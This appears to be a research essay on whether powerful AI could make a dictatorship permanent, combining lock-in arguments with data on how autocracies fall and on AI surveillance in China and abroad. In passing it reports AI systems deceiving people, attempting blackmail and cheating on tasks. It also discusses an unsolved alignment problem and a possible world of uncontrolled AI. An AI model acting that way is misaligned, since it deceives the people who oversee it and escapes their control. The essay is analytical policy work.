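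He recommended letting individuals use new technologies while watching governments closely, and keeping many governments in competition. He also wanted historians to teach the public about the link between centralised power and totalitarian rule. He did not ask any country to get ahead of the others.

### AI, dystopia and the lock-in of values

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) listed "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He thought lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, and above all to leaders. He warned that democracies could slide into totalitarian rule or fall to people who captured the state.

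Dafoe also identified a weakness of dictatorships that Caplan had largely passed over. A dictator who orders his troops to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and troops have often refused. Autonomous weapons would remove that check. Aschenbrenner and Amodei later gave the same reason for thinking that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dafoe thanked Amodei, among others, for comments, conversations and related work, which shows that the two had discussed such questions but not which of them had the idea first.

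Dafoe thought AI might also strengthen citizens. Personal AI advisers could help people take part in politics, and other tools could help them find allies and coordinate their votes. But he suspected that good enough advisers would arrive only when AI was already close to human ability in every area, so a government might have the surveillance well before its citizens had this help. Surveillance could also have good uses, such as checking that countries were keeping an agreement on AI. New forms of encryption might let police search data for evidence of crime without reading the rest.

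In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gave permanent tyranny a clearer place among existential catastrophes. Humanity could lose its potential by dying out, by suffering a permanent collapse of civilisation, or by entering an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord measured the loss against the future humanity could otherwise have had, so such a world could be an existential catastrophe even if many people in it had lives worth living.

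The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Dystopia* describes Ord's three types of dystopia, which differ in how many of their inhabitants want them. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants, and it might come about if countries were trapped in a ruinous competition that none could leave on its own. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want, perhaps because they share a mistaken ideology.

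The argument for a democratic lead is mainly about enforced dystopias, but very persuasive AI could turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one. The government would then need few police, and an honest opinion poll would show that most people were satisfied. Anyone who calls such a world a catastrophe has to hold either that people can be wrong about what is good or that their satisfaction doesn't count if their rulers manufactured it.

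The philosopher William MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to "value lock-in", an event that causes a single value system, or set of value systems, to persist for an extremely long time. He thought that people today are probably wrong about some important moral questions, as earlier generations were about slavery, so locking in even the values of a present-day democracy could be a disaster. He wanted a world that kept many views alive and could keep improving its morals.

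### What the later argument changed

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide for people choosing careers, refers readers to Caplan, Dafoe and Ord, so these works form a recognisable tradition. Proponents of a democratic lead share its ideas that permanence makes a tyranny far worse than its daily cruelty alone would, and that one actor might use superintelligence to rule the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since examined the technical side of permanence.

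Proponents of a democratic lead in AI think in terms of a few years, a far shorter timescale than in earlier writing. Caplan thought in terms of a thousand years, and Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI expert saw about a 10 percent chance that AI would outdo humans at every task within a decade. The danger is also now associated with a particular country, China. Bostrom's examples were religious and ecological movements and unnamed owners of a machine, and Caplan thought China had moved from totalitarianism to ordinary authoritarian rule, which he considered durable but much less dangerous. Finally, the main proposed remedy is now a lead in AI for democracies.

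Among the earlier writers, Caplan feared any unchecked world power, whoever held it. MacAskill held roughly the same view, since he worried about any set of values that could no longer change. Bostrom thought a good singleton might be the best protection against a bad one, and for him the aims and design of the power mattered most. A reader replying to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, quoted a later passage in which he wrote that global governance and comprehensive surveillance would protect humanity against a wide range of dangerous technologies. Bostrom added that the strength of this reason for adopting them depends on how likely such technologies are, and he went on to discuss the drawbacks.

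Some recent work in the field starts from ideology rather than unchecked power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800 largely to fanatical ideologies, and treats fanaticism as a more useful concept than totalitarianism because it captures what people ultimately want. This is closer to the Disposition premise, since it makes the beliefs of whoever controls superintelligent AI the central question.

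The claim that a race by democracies is a later addition is better supported. Neither Bostrom's two papers nor Caplan's chapter proposes such a race as the remedy. Dafoe warned that racing would probably leave too little time for safety and devoted part of his agenda to avoiding or ending a race. He anticipated Amodei's entente by asking whether one side could form a winning coalition, but he listed this as a research question alongside arms control. Amodei's ranking of threats keeps some of the older suspicion, while Altman's article leaves it out.

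Caplan's chapter contains one argument for a democratic lead, which is that free countries undermine totalitarian ones by being visibly richer and by outpacing them. But they also have to remain numerous and independent, and a coalition that grew until every holdout joined, as Amodei proposed in 2024, could work against that. Amodei's 2026 version, in which members keep authority over their own affairs, would worry Caplan less. Among the alternatives to a race, an AI treaty between independent countries would leave their number unchanged, but he would distrust a world regulator strong enough to stop any government from building superintelligence, because it would resemble the environmental agency that he feared would become a world state.

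## How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Dictatorships have usually ended within a few decades. The Permanence premise is that powerful AI could change this by letting a ruler remove every threat to his power. Whether that is plausible depends on what has brought autocrats down, how often each cause has done so, and what AI could do about it.

### How autocracies have ended

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through regular procedures such as elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205 of the 303, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik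 counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, even if no soldiers took part, so the 205 include Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced in 1964.

Dictators have had more to fear from their colleagues than from popular revolts. That balance has shifted somewhat since the Cold War, with fewer coups and more revolts, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. One reason is that military regimes, which mostly change leaders by coup, fell from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to below 10 percent later.

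A regime often outlives its ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years, while the average time before a leader's ouster was about seven. When a dictator fell, his regime survived about half the time. When the regime fell too, another autocracy replaced it more often than a democracy did. A country can therefore stay autocratic for much longer than any one regime lasts. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy was 28 years in one dataset that Geddes and colleagues used for comparison, and 23 in another.

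How long a dictatorship lasts depends heavily on its type. Military regimes collapsed at a rate of about 13 percent a year and monarchies at about 2 percent, though there were only 19 monarchies. The median was eight years for both military regimes and personalist ones, in which a single ruler controls policy and appointments. Regimes run by a dominant party, like China's, usually lasted much longer, and more than 60 percent of their collapses involved some form of force. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) found that concentrating power in one man made military-led regimes more durable.

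Both datasets record the event that ended a ruler or regime, but the reasons behind it are harder to count. Economic failure or a loss of faith in the system may lead to a coup, a revolt or a negotiated exit. Geddes and colleagues point out that an influential earlier study, which concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships, counted only transitions to democracy. It therefore missed every case in which a crisis brought down one dictatorship and another took over.

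### What AI would do about each threat

Amodei names four tools that worry him most: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He does not claim that all their uses are bad, and he thinks democracies need some of them for defence. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, imagines millions of robot police, AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, and lie detection that almost never fails. No state has any of these in the form they describe.

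Surveillance and lie detection would be the most useful tools against coups, because plotters have to find one another and agree on a plan in secret. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the messages there. It might then be able to list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. Watching a few hundred generals, ministers and party officials this way would be far easier than watching a whole nation, and a reliable lie detector would let a ruler test their loyalty every week.

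Making coups impossible can add decades to a ruler's time in power, but he will still be vulnerable to death, war and revolt. Svolik describes "established autocrats" who have become so strong that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century, and his inner circle never removed him. Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke, Saddam Hussein until a foreign army overthrew him, and Muammar Qaddafi until an uprising overthrew him.

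A dictatorship's main defence against revolt would be autonomous weapons. Amodei describes a swarm of millions or even billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all coordinated by a more powerful one, that could follow every citizen. The regime could also use surveillance to find disloyal groups before they had time to organise.

AI propaganda might make force unnecessary. An AI companion that had talked with someone for years could tailor its arguments to them, and Amodei thinks such systems could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that some people have already developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots or become attached to AI "girlfriends". These cases show that AI can strongly influence some people, but they are weak evidence that a government could make most of a population loyal, especially if people knew who controlled the companion.

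Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could speed up research enough to eliminate ageing, so a dictator might never die of old age. They also cite an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age. The gain is small because most dictators lose power in some other way first. If AI removed the other threats to a dictator's rule, ageing would become the main limit on how long he could rule, and eliminating it would matter much more.

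Better weapons and better advice would both make a dictatorship less likely to lose a war. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck", named after the statesman who unified Germany, that could advise a ruler on diplomacy and military strategy. It might have advised Hitler against starting the war that destroyed his regime, but he could have ignored it, and even a well-advised ruler can lose to a stronger enemy.

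AI could protect a regime from economic failure by doing the work. Workers who can be replaced by machines cannot bring down a government by striking. AI could also produce enough wealth to buy people's support. Rulers already try to buy support. In 2011, Bashar al-Asad's government in Syria froze electricity prices, increased heating subsidies and raised public salaries before the first protests. When the protests came anyway, it turned to arrests and live ammunition.

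The last danger to the regime is that its officials stop believing in the system, which Caplan considered a major reason totalitarian states soften. The regime could direct propaganda at officials as well as the public. More simply, it could replace officials with AI systems, which would not admire richer and freer countries unless they were badly designed.

### Rulers who no longer need people

The basic purpose of the proposals for robot police, drones and AI officials is to free a ruler from depending on people who can refuse to obey him.

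Romania shows how much this dependence can matter. In December 1989 riots broke out in Timişoara after years of severe shortages. Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered his security forces to clear the streets. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days the new authorities had arrested Ceauşescu, and after a brief military trial they executed him and his wife.

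Amodei points out that this dependence also limits how cruel an autocracy can be, because most people will do only so much.

Obedient machines would also solve a problem that Svolik considers basic to repression. A ruler who relies on soldiers to put down his opponents has to give them weapons and money, and they can use both against him. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and poorly equipped for this reason, and Mao insisted that the Party must always command the gun. But a weak army may also be unable to save a ruler from a mass revolt. With obedient machines, he could have a strong force without fearing it. (Elected governments also depend on people who can refuse unlawful orders, so the loss of this check is dangerous in any country.)

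Some of this dependence would be much easier to end than the rest. A few thousand machines might be enough to guard a palace, which would protect the ruler from most coups. Controlling the streets of a country of 1.4 billion people would take a huge number of robots or drones, as well as factories and repair shops to keep them running. The "powerful AI" in Amodei's definition has no body, although it could control existing machines and design new ones. So an autocrat whose country developed powerful AI would still have to build the machines before he was safe.

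That period might be the most dangerous of his rule. His officers would see that he was about to stop needing them, and they would still have the weapons to prevent it. He could hide the programme, pay them well or begin with units that seemed harmless, but they would still have a reason to act while they could.

### How a regime could keep its goals for centuries

Robot police could keep a ruler in power for the rest of his life. Keeping his system going for a thousand years would also require something that continues to pursue the same goals after everyone who chose them is dead. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a proponent of the lock-in idea admitted that his own discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since made the argument in much more detail.

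They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They ask whether a very stable regime would be feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to create one.

A regime first needs a precise record of what it wants. Constitutions and scriptures are poor records because nobody can ask their authors about a situation they did not foresee. A digital mind could answer such questions. It might be a copy of the founder's brain, or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Officials could store it unchanged and start a fresh copy whenever they disagreed about what the founders would have wanted.

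The record also has to survive. The simplest protection is to store several copies and use the version most of them share. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong at a particular point, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Engineers have other methods that achieve the same thing with less storage. The regime could also protect the record against fires and earthquakes by keeping copies in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

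Next, the regime needs AI systems that actually pursue the recorded goals. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime with no serious rivals would face an easier version. It could use systems no cleverer than humans, which are easier to check, and it could check them with slow, expensive methods because no competitor would overtake it in the meantime. It could also accept systems whose values differed a little from the founders', since the next generation of human officials would probably differ more.

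Loyal AI systems might still change as they learned about the world. The regime could regularly reset them to an earlier state that it had tested, or put them through simulated crises to see whether they would betray it. It could also have several systems with different experiences judge the same case, and then act on the majority's judgment. If an idea made its systems doubt the founders' principles, the regime could keep that idea from them. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress.

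These methods work best against random errors. If all the copies have the same flaw from their training, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote among them will not reveal it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every source of change. They consider their arguments about storing goals and defending the regime solid, but are somewhat less sure about alignment and drift.

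Finally, the regime has to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Its machines would do all the essential work, including producing energy and goods, so people could no longer harm it by refusing to cooperate. They would have to attack it, and the regime could watch for that.

Watching everyone with AI would be expensive at first. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 processors, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, assigning one such system to each of China's 1.4 billion people around the clock would cost about $120 trillion a year, several times the country's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the annual cost to about $1.2 trillion, which a rich state could pay. A regime might also manage with much less, since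 it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space to start a competing civilisation.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such a regime could last for millions of years on Earth. Natural disasters would be a minor threat, because machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy if dust blocked out the sun. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, unless it met aliens.

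The last step depends on the strong assumption that the regime has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's major powers set it up together. A dictator who rules one country among several lacks that dominance. The argument for global lock-in is therefore better developed than the argument for domestic lock-in, though many of the same methods would help a national regime control its own population.

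### How far the risk would have to fall

A regime with a 5 percent chance of collapse each year has an even chance of surviving about 13.5 years, close to the median of 14 years that Geddes and colleagues found. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its annual chance of collapse would have to be 0.07 percent, about one seventy-second as high.

As an illustration, the table divides the 5 percent among causes in the proportions Svolik found, then shows what would happen if AI completely removed some of those causes.

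| Risk that AI removes | Remaining yearly risk | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13.5 years | Practically zero |
| Coups | 1.6% | About 43 years | About 1 in 12 million |
| Coups, uprisings and pressure to democratise | 0.6% | About 116 years | About 1 in 390 |
| Everything except foreign intervention | 0.26% | About 262 years | About 7% |
| 98.6% of the risk from every cause | 0.07% | About 1,000 years | 50% |

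These figures are not forecasts, because Svolik's proportions describe the fall of leaders, and many coups replace the leader but leave the regime in place. The real risk also changes from year to year. The example shows that a regime could become far more durable without becoming permanent. Ending coups would roughly triple the regime's half-life, but even perfect control at home would give it only about a 7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years if foreign countries remained as dangerous as they have been.

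A dictatorship's risk of collapse need not fall all at once. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruler could begin by making his regime safe for a few decades and use that time to make it safer still. If the yearly risk started at 5 percent and halved every 20 years, the regime would have slightly less than a one in four chance of never collapsing. Nearly all of the risk would come in the first century, so the regime's opponents would have their best chance early on.

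Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI could reduce a dictatorship's risk of collapse almost to zero, and otherwise expects dictatorships to go on collapsing as before. That person should give a regime with powerful AI about a 10 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. That may be enough for an argument based on the stakes, but the 10 percent is only an assumption, and we can't work out the right figure from past cases.

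### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI would not settle who inherits power. If the machines obey one man, his death leaves them without a commander. If they obey whoever holds a certain office, his rivals will fight over the office. If they serve a fixed set of goals, no living person controls them, and few dictators would accept that while they were alive.

A ruler could try to combine these arrangements by having the machines obey him until he died and then obey a named heir. Monarchies do something similar without AI and have had the lowest failure rate of any type of regime. Other autocracies may find it harder. Svolik argues that rules such as term limits and collective leadership restrain a dictator only if his colleagues could remove him. Such rules worked in China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, each of whom was first among equals, but they could not restrain Mao or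 Deng Xiaoping. AI that protected a ruler from his colleagues might also free him from the rules that would have produced an orderly succession.

Rivals could start competing for control of the machines while the ruler was still alive. A coup today requires many people to cooperate, but a coup against an automated army might need only one person with the right access codes. The engineers who maintain the system and the security chief who guards it would both be threats to the ruler. Amodei has a related worry that in democracies, too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people operate a drone army.

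A ruling group could require several members to approve any important order. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could also build AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, which could make collective rule much more stable. In Svolik's account, dictatorships are violent partly because no independent authority can make the dictator and his allies keep their agreements. An AI enforcer could become that authority, but everyone would have to trust the engineers who built it.

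The machines might also disobey. Amodei notes that AI systems have deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated on tasks, and he describes training them as more of an art than a science. A dictator who replaced his army with such systems might not understand them as well as he had understood his generals.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that a careful regime could probably solve the simpler version of the alignment problem, given enough time. They add that if nobody solves it, the likely result is a world ruled by AI systems that nobody controls. That would be a disaster, but not a permanent human dictatorship. The Permanence premise therefore requires an autocrat to get dependable AI, and he might have much less time to test it if he were racing another country.

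Foreign countries can also threaten any regime that doesn't rule the world, by invading, supporting rebels, hacking its machines or showing its people a better way to live. An automated state may be especially vulnerable to hacking, since one flaw could affect its army, police and factories at once. Finnveden and colleagues call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about whether a dominant regime could defend itself.

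A dictatorship might withstand outside pressure because nuclear weapons already discourage invasion, and powerful AI might help it defend its networks and shut out foreign ideas. Other autocracies might also help it survive, or the free countries might disappear. But autocracies could still go to war with one another.

Rulers and their successors can change their minds. A future dictator with complete control could soften his system, as Khrushchev and Deng did, or even allow elections. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could never revise. A country that froze its society and stopped developing new technology would also fall behind any rivals.

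But a ruler could start the process without wanting a permanent dictatorship. AI might make events move so quickly that he needed much stronger controls just to stay alive and in office. Once he had paid for loyal machines and constant checks on them, making the system last longer might cost little more. His successors would then inherit most of what they needed to make the dictatorship permanent, although some of them would still have to choose to keep it.

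## What AI surveillance has done for autocracies so far

No government yet has the robot police or near-perfect lie detectors that would make the Permanence premise easy to believe. But the Chinese police have used databases, cameras and software against political opponents for more than twenty years, and other autocracies have bought or built similar tools. Researchers have found that regimes gain modestly from these tools. Nearly all of the gains concern protest, although coups have removed far more dictators than protests have.

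### Finding the organisers

People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a dictator's police cannot easily tell the few committed opponents who might organise a protest from the many people who would only join one. A ruler who cannot identify the organisers has to buy goodwill from everybody through welfare and public services. Xu (2020) argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that once digital surveillance lets the police find the organisers, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

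Xu tested the idea on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases, internet monitoring tools and identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes a complaint to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted police in the petitioner's home area, who sent officers to stop the trip.

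About 40 prefectures, the level of government between province and county, had finished this phase by 2005, and some 280 finished it later. Xu compared how county budgets changed in the two groups. After 2005, the counties with a working system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in social spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra money for security, so the extra security spending does not fully explain it.

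The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017 on a US congressional commission's list, which certainly misses some prisoners. Pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, against an average of 0.13. That is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to only about 60 more known detentions a year across all the pilot counties.

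By 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggested that the police might already have arrested most of the dissidents, which would be a success for the regime, or that people might have learned to hide, which would be a failure, but could not tell which. Xu's data on arrests and budgets show what the police did with their new information, but not whether the government became safer.

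### Facial recognition and unrest

Little of the early Golden Shield was AI in today's sense, but facial recognition is. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, about 28,000 of them between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter.

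It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the software look like a cause of protest. The economists therefore used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help to predict whether a given prefecture will have unrest too. They found that the same weather favourable to protest led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. A stock of the technology one standard deviation larger cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, and by at least half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Nor did AI bought by bodies such as schools, hospitals and public banks, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from better local government in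 general.

This is the best direct evidence that AI already helps an autocracy suppress dissent, but it has weaknesses. The result for facial recognition without cameras is statistically significant at the usual threshold in some versions of the analysis and narrowly misses it in others. The method also measures how strongly unrest responds to an opportunity, not how much unrest there is. In average weather, the prefectures had more unrest when their police owned more cameras and software, perhaps because the police bought them in response to trouble. Nearly half of the recorded events were threats, such as threats of a boycott, and only a quarter were protests. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of the total in Xinjiang.

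Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their findings on police jobs bear more directly on the Permanence premise. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. So software can replace some of the people who watch the public, but it has not replaced the officers who make arrests, whose refusal to obey can bring down a ruler.

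The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with high unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, or 49 percent more, many of them for commercial customers. Such firms were also three times as likely to start exporting. The economists described a loop in which spending on repression funds innovation that makes repression more effective. The firms gained partly because police contracts gave them access to government data such as street video. Such video is valuable for recognising faces but probably less so for building the general-purpose models on which the United States and China now compete.

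### Exports

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals made between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Anthropic's *2028* paper goes further than this evidence in saying that Chinese exports have helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent and entrench themselves.

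Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less free at the same time. Neither trend appeared in the data for mature democracies.

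Democracies still bought more surveillance AI overall. The average mature democracy signed 18 deals with foreign suppliers, compared with between eight and nine for the average autocracy or weak democracy. This is partly because democracies are richer. China's own deals were split almost evenly between the two groups.

The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, which rarely describe how a customer used the product. The database includes security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao and software that helped Brazil's police seize drug money. Some cases are much more troubling. A Wall Street Journal investigation cited by the economists reported that Huawei technicians had helped governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on their opponents. But a government that plans to weaken its elections may buy cameras as one of several steps, and it might have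 succeeded without them. Beraja and colleagues conclude only that China "may be exporting its surveillance state".

### Evidence from other dictatorships

*The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) followed 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, of which 37 collapsed. The survivors had on average used more digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. Regimes that used more of it also faced a lower risk of protest. This is the only one of these studies that looks directly at survival, but it can't show that the technology kept regimes in power. Governments with sophisticated surveillance also tend to have more money, better-organised police and stronger ruling parties, all of which help a regime last.

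They also found that digital repression tended to accompany torture and killing. This runs against Xu's suggestion that better information lets a regime prevent protests quietly and so avoid open violence.

In Syria, digital information seems to have changed whom the government killed. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Anita Gohdes classified records of the regime's killings during the civil war as targeted or indiscriminate and compared them with internet access in each area. A larger share of the killings were targeted where people could get online, and more were indiscriminate where the government restricted access. Gohdes argued that the regime faced a trade-off, since shutting down the internet hampered its opponents but also cut off intelligence about them.

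The pattern fits that explanation, but the government did not choose at random where to allow access, and it may have cut connections in the places it planned to bombard. The regime fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024, after more than a decade of using these methods.

### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, a region in north-western China that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, has had the most intensive surveillance system. Human Rights Watch examined part of it in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Its researchers obtained a mobile app that police and other officials used to add to and search a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and worked with a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer the app.

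The code showed that officials entered personal details ranging from blood type to car number plate. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, such as those who had recently returned from abroad. Behaviour it treated as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and not mixing with neighbours. The system could then send an official to investigate and record the result.

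Leaked government documents, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in November 2019, show that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent over 15,000 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706.

Anthropic cites Xinjiang as a case of repression on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. The speed and reach of the lists support this, but Soviet police under Stalin and Chinese officials under Mao used paper files to lock up far more people. Xinjiang also needed many officials to visit homes, type in the answers, run the checkpoints and guard the camps, and it recruited police by the tens of thousands. The system made each of them more useful but did not make the government less dependent on their obedience.

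The categories were also crude. High electricity use is a poor sign of political violence, and a better-designed system would have flagged fewer people. But if the government aimed to frighten a whole population into giving up its customs and did not mind punishing innocent people, an inaccurate AI tool could still serve it.

### Language models in censorship and policing

The systems in these studies could match a face or find a keyword, but they could not understand text, so a person had to decide whether a sarcastic post was an attack on the Party. Large language models can make such judgements at little cost, which could remove one of the main limits on mass surveillance.

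In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant for training a language model to find sensitive Chinese-language material. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, as well as discussion of Taiwan and the armed forces. The leak did not reveal who had built the system or how well it worked. In *The Party's AI* (December 2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described how AI had spread more widely through China's online censorship, policing, courts and prisons.

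OpenAI has also reported attempts to use ChatGPT for surveillance. In February 2025 it said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help write and debug code and draft sales material for a tool that would monitor Western social media for protests about China. In October 2025 it described a user who wanted help planning a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that this second system was ever built.

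Anthropic reported in April 2025 on a business that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts for several clients. The business also used Claude to decide when each account should comment on, share or like a post. None of the content spread widely. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled those run by states but did not confirm that a government was involved.

These reports would miss a Chinese police force that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, because no foreign company would see it. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose which cases to publish, and both have urged Washington to worry about Chinese AI. Nobody has yet studied language models the way Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition, so there is no good estimate of how much language models have reduced dissent.

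### Protests that surveillance did not stop

In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou abused China's Covid tracking system to try to stop a protest. Rural banks had frozen people's savings, and depositors were planning to travel to the city to complain. Officials turned 1,317 depositors' health codes red, which barred them from public transport and most public places. The Chinese public was outraged, and the city punished five officials. In July a large crowd of depositors demonstrated in Zhengzhou anyway.

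A bigger failure came in November, after a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many blamed Covid restrictions for trapping them. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities and on university campuses, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Some called for Xi Jinping to step down. China then had perhaps the most extensive surveillance of any large country, with every resident's movements tied to a phone, but it did not prevent the protests.

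Surveillance did help the police afterwards. They telephoned and questioned people whose phones had been near the demonstrations, and the crowds did not return. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within about two weeks, but the virus was already spreading too fast for the restrictions to work, so it is unclear how much the protests influenced the decision.

Smaller protests are common. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counts them in its China Dissent Monitor from news, social media and civil society groups. It recorded 937 in the third quarter of 2024, 27 percent more than a year earlier, though better reporting may explain part of the rise. Most of the protests involved workers demanding unpaid wages or homebuyers with unfinished flats, and did not challenge the Party's rule. The news database used in *AI-tocracy* averages about 330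 events a quarter for the whole country, even counting threats and demands, so it probably misses most unrest.

China's surveillance system is also less unified than its reputation suggests. Local governments buy much of it themselves. The 28,000 police contracts in Beraja and colleagues' data went to 1,095 companies, and systems from different suppliers often do not work together. The state also still relies on people on the ground. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe surveillance under Xi as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

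China's social credit system is the best-known example of exaggeration. China has no national score that determines each citizen's life, but many Western accounts described one after *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, described Chinese plans for a nationwide system to assess everyone's conduct. Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, explained in 2022 that the name "social credit" covers a patchwork of regulatory files and blacklists, much of it low-tech and aimed at companies. Some cities tried points schemes, which mostly had little effect on residents.

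China's social credit system can do harm. Courts blacklist people who have not paid their debts, which stops them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Local governments have also used social credit against journalists and protesters. But these punishments rely on ordinary records and need little AI.

### The autocrat's information problem

Surveillance is meant to tell a ruler what people really think, but Xu acknowledged that arrests based on it could make citizens more guarded and worsen the regime's information over time. This gives governments a reason to hide such repression.

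Several studies have looked at how Chinese citizens respond to surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, asking about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with public cameras. They argue that people's reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and whether they realise that the state intends it for control. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, used a survey experiment and 50 interviews to study how people feel when they learn about control that the state normally hides. Surveys on such subjects are harder to trust in an autocracy, because respondents may be as careful with a researcher as with the police.

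Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they start to police themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and learn that small offences are rarely punished. The effect Xu found on arrests also faded, which suggests that a study of a new system may overstate what the system will do ten years later.

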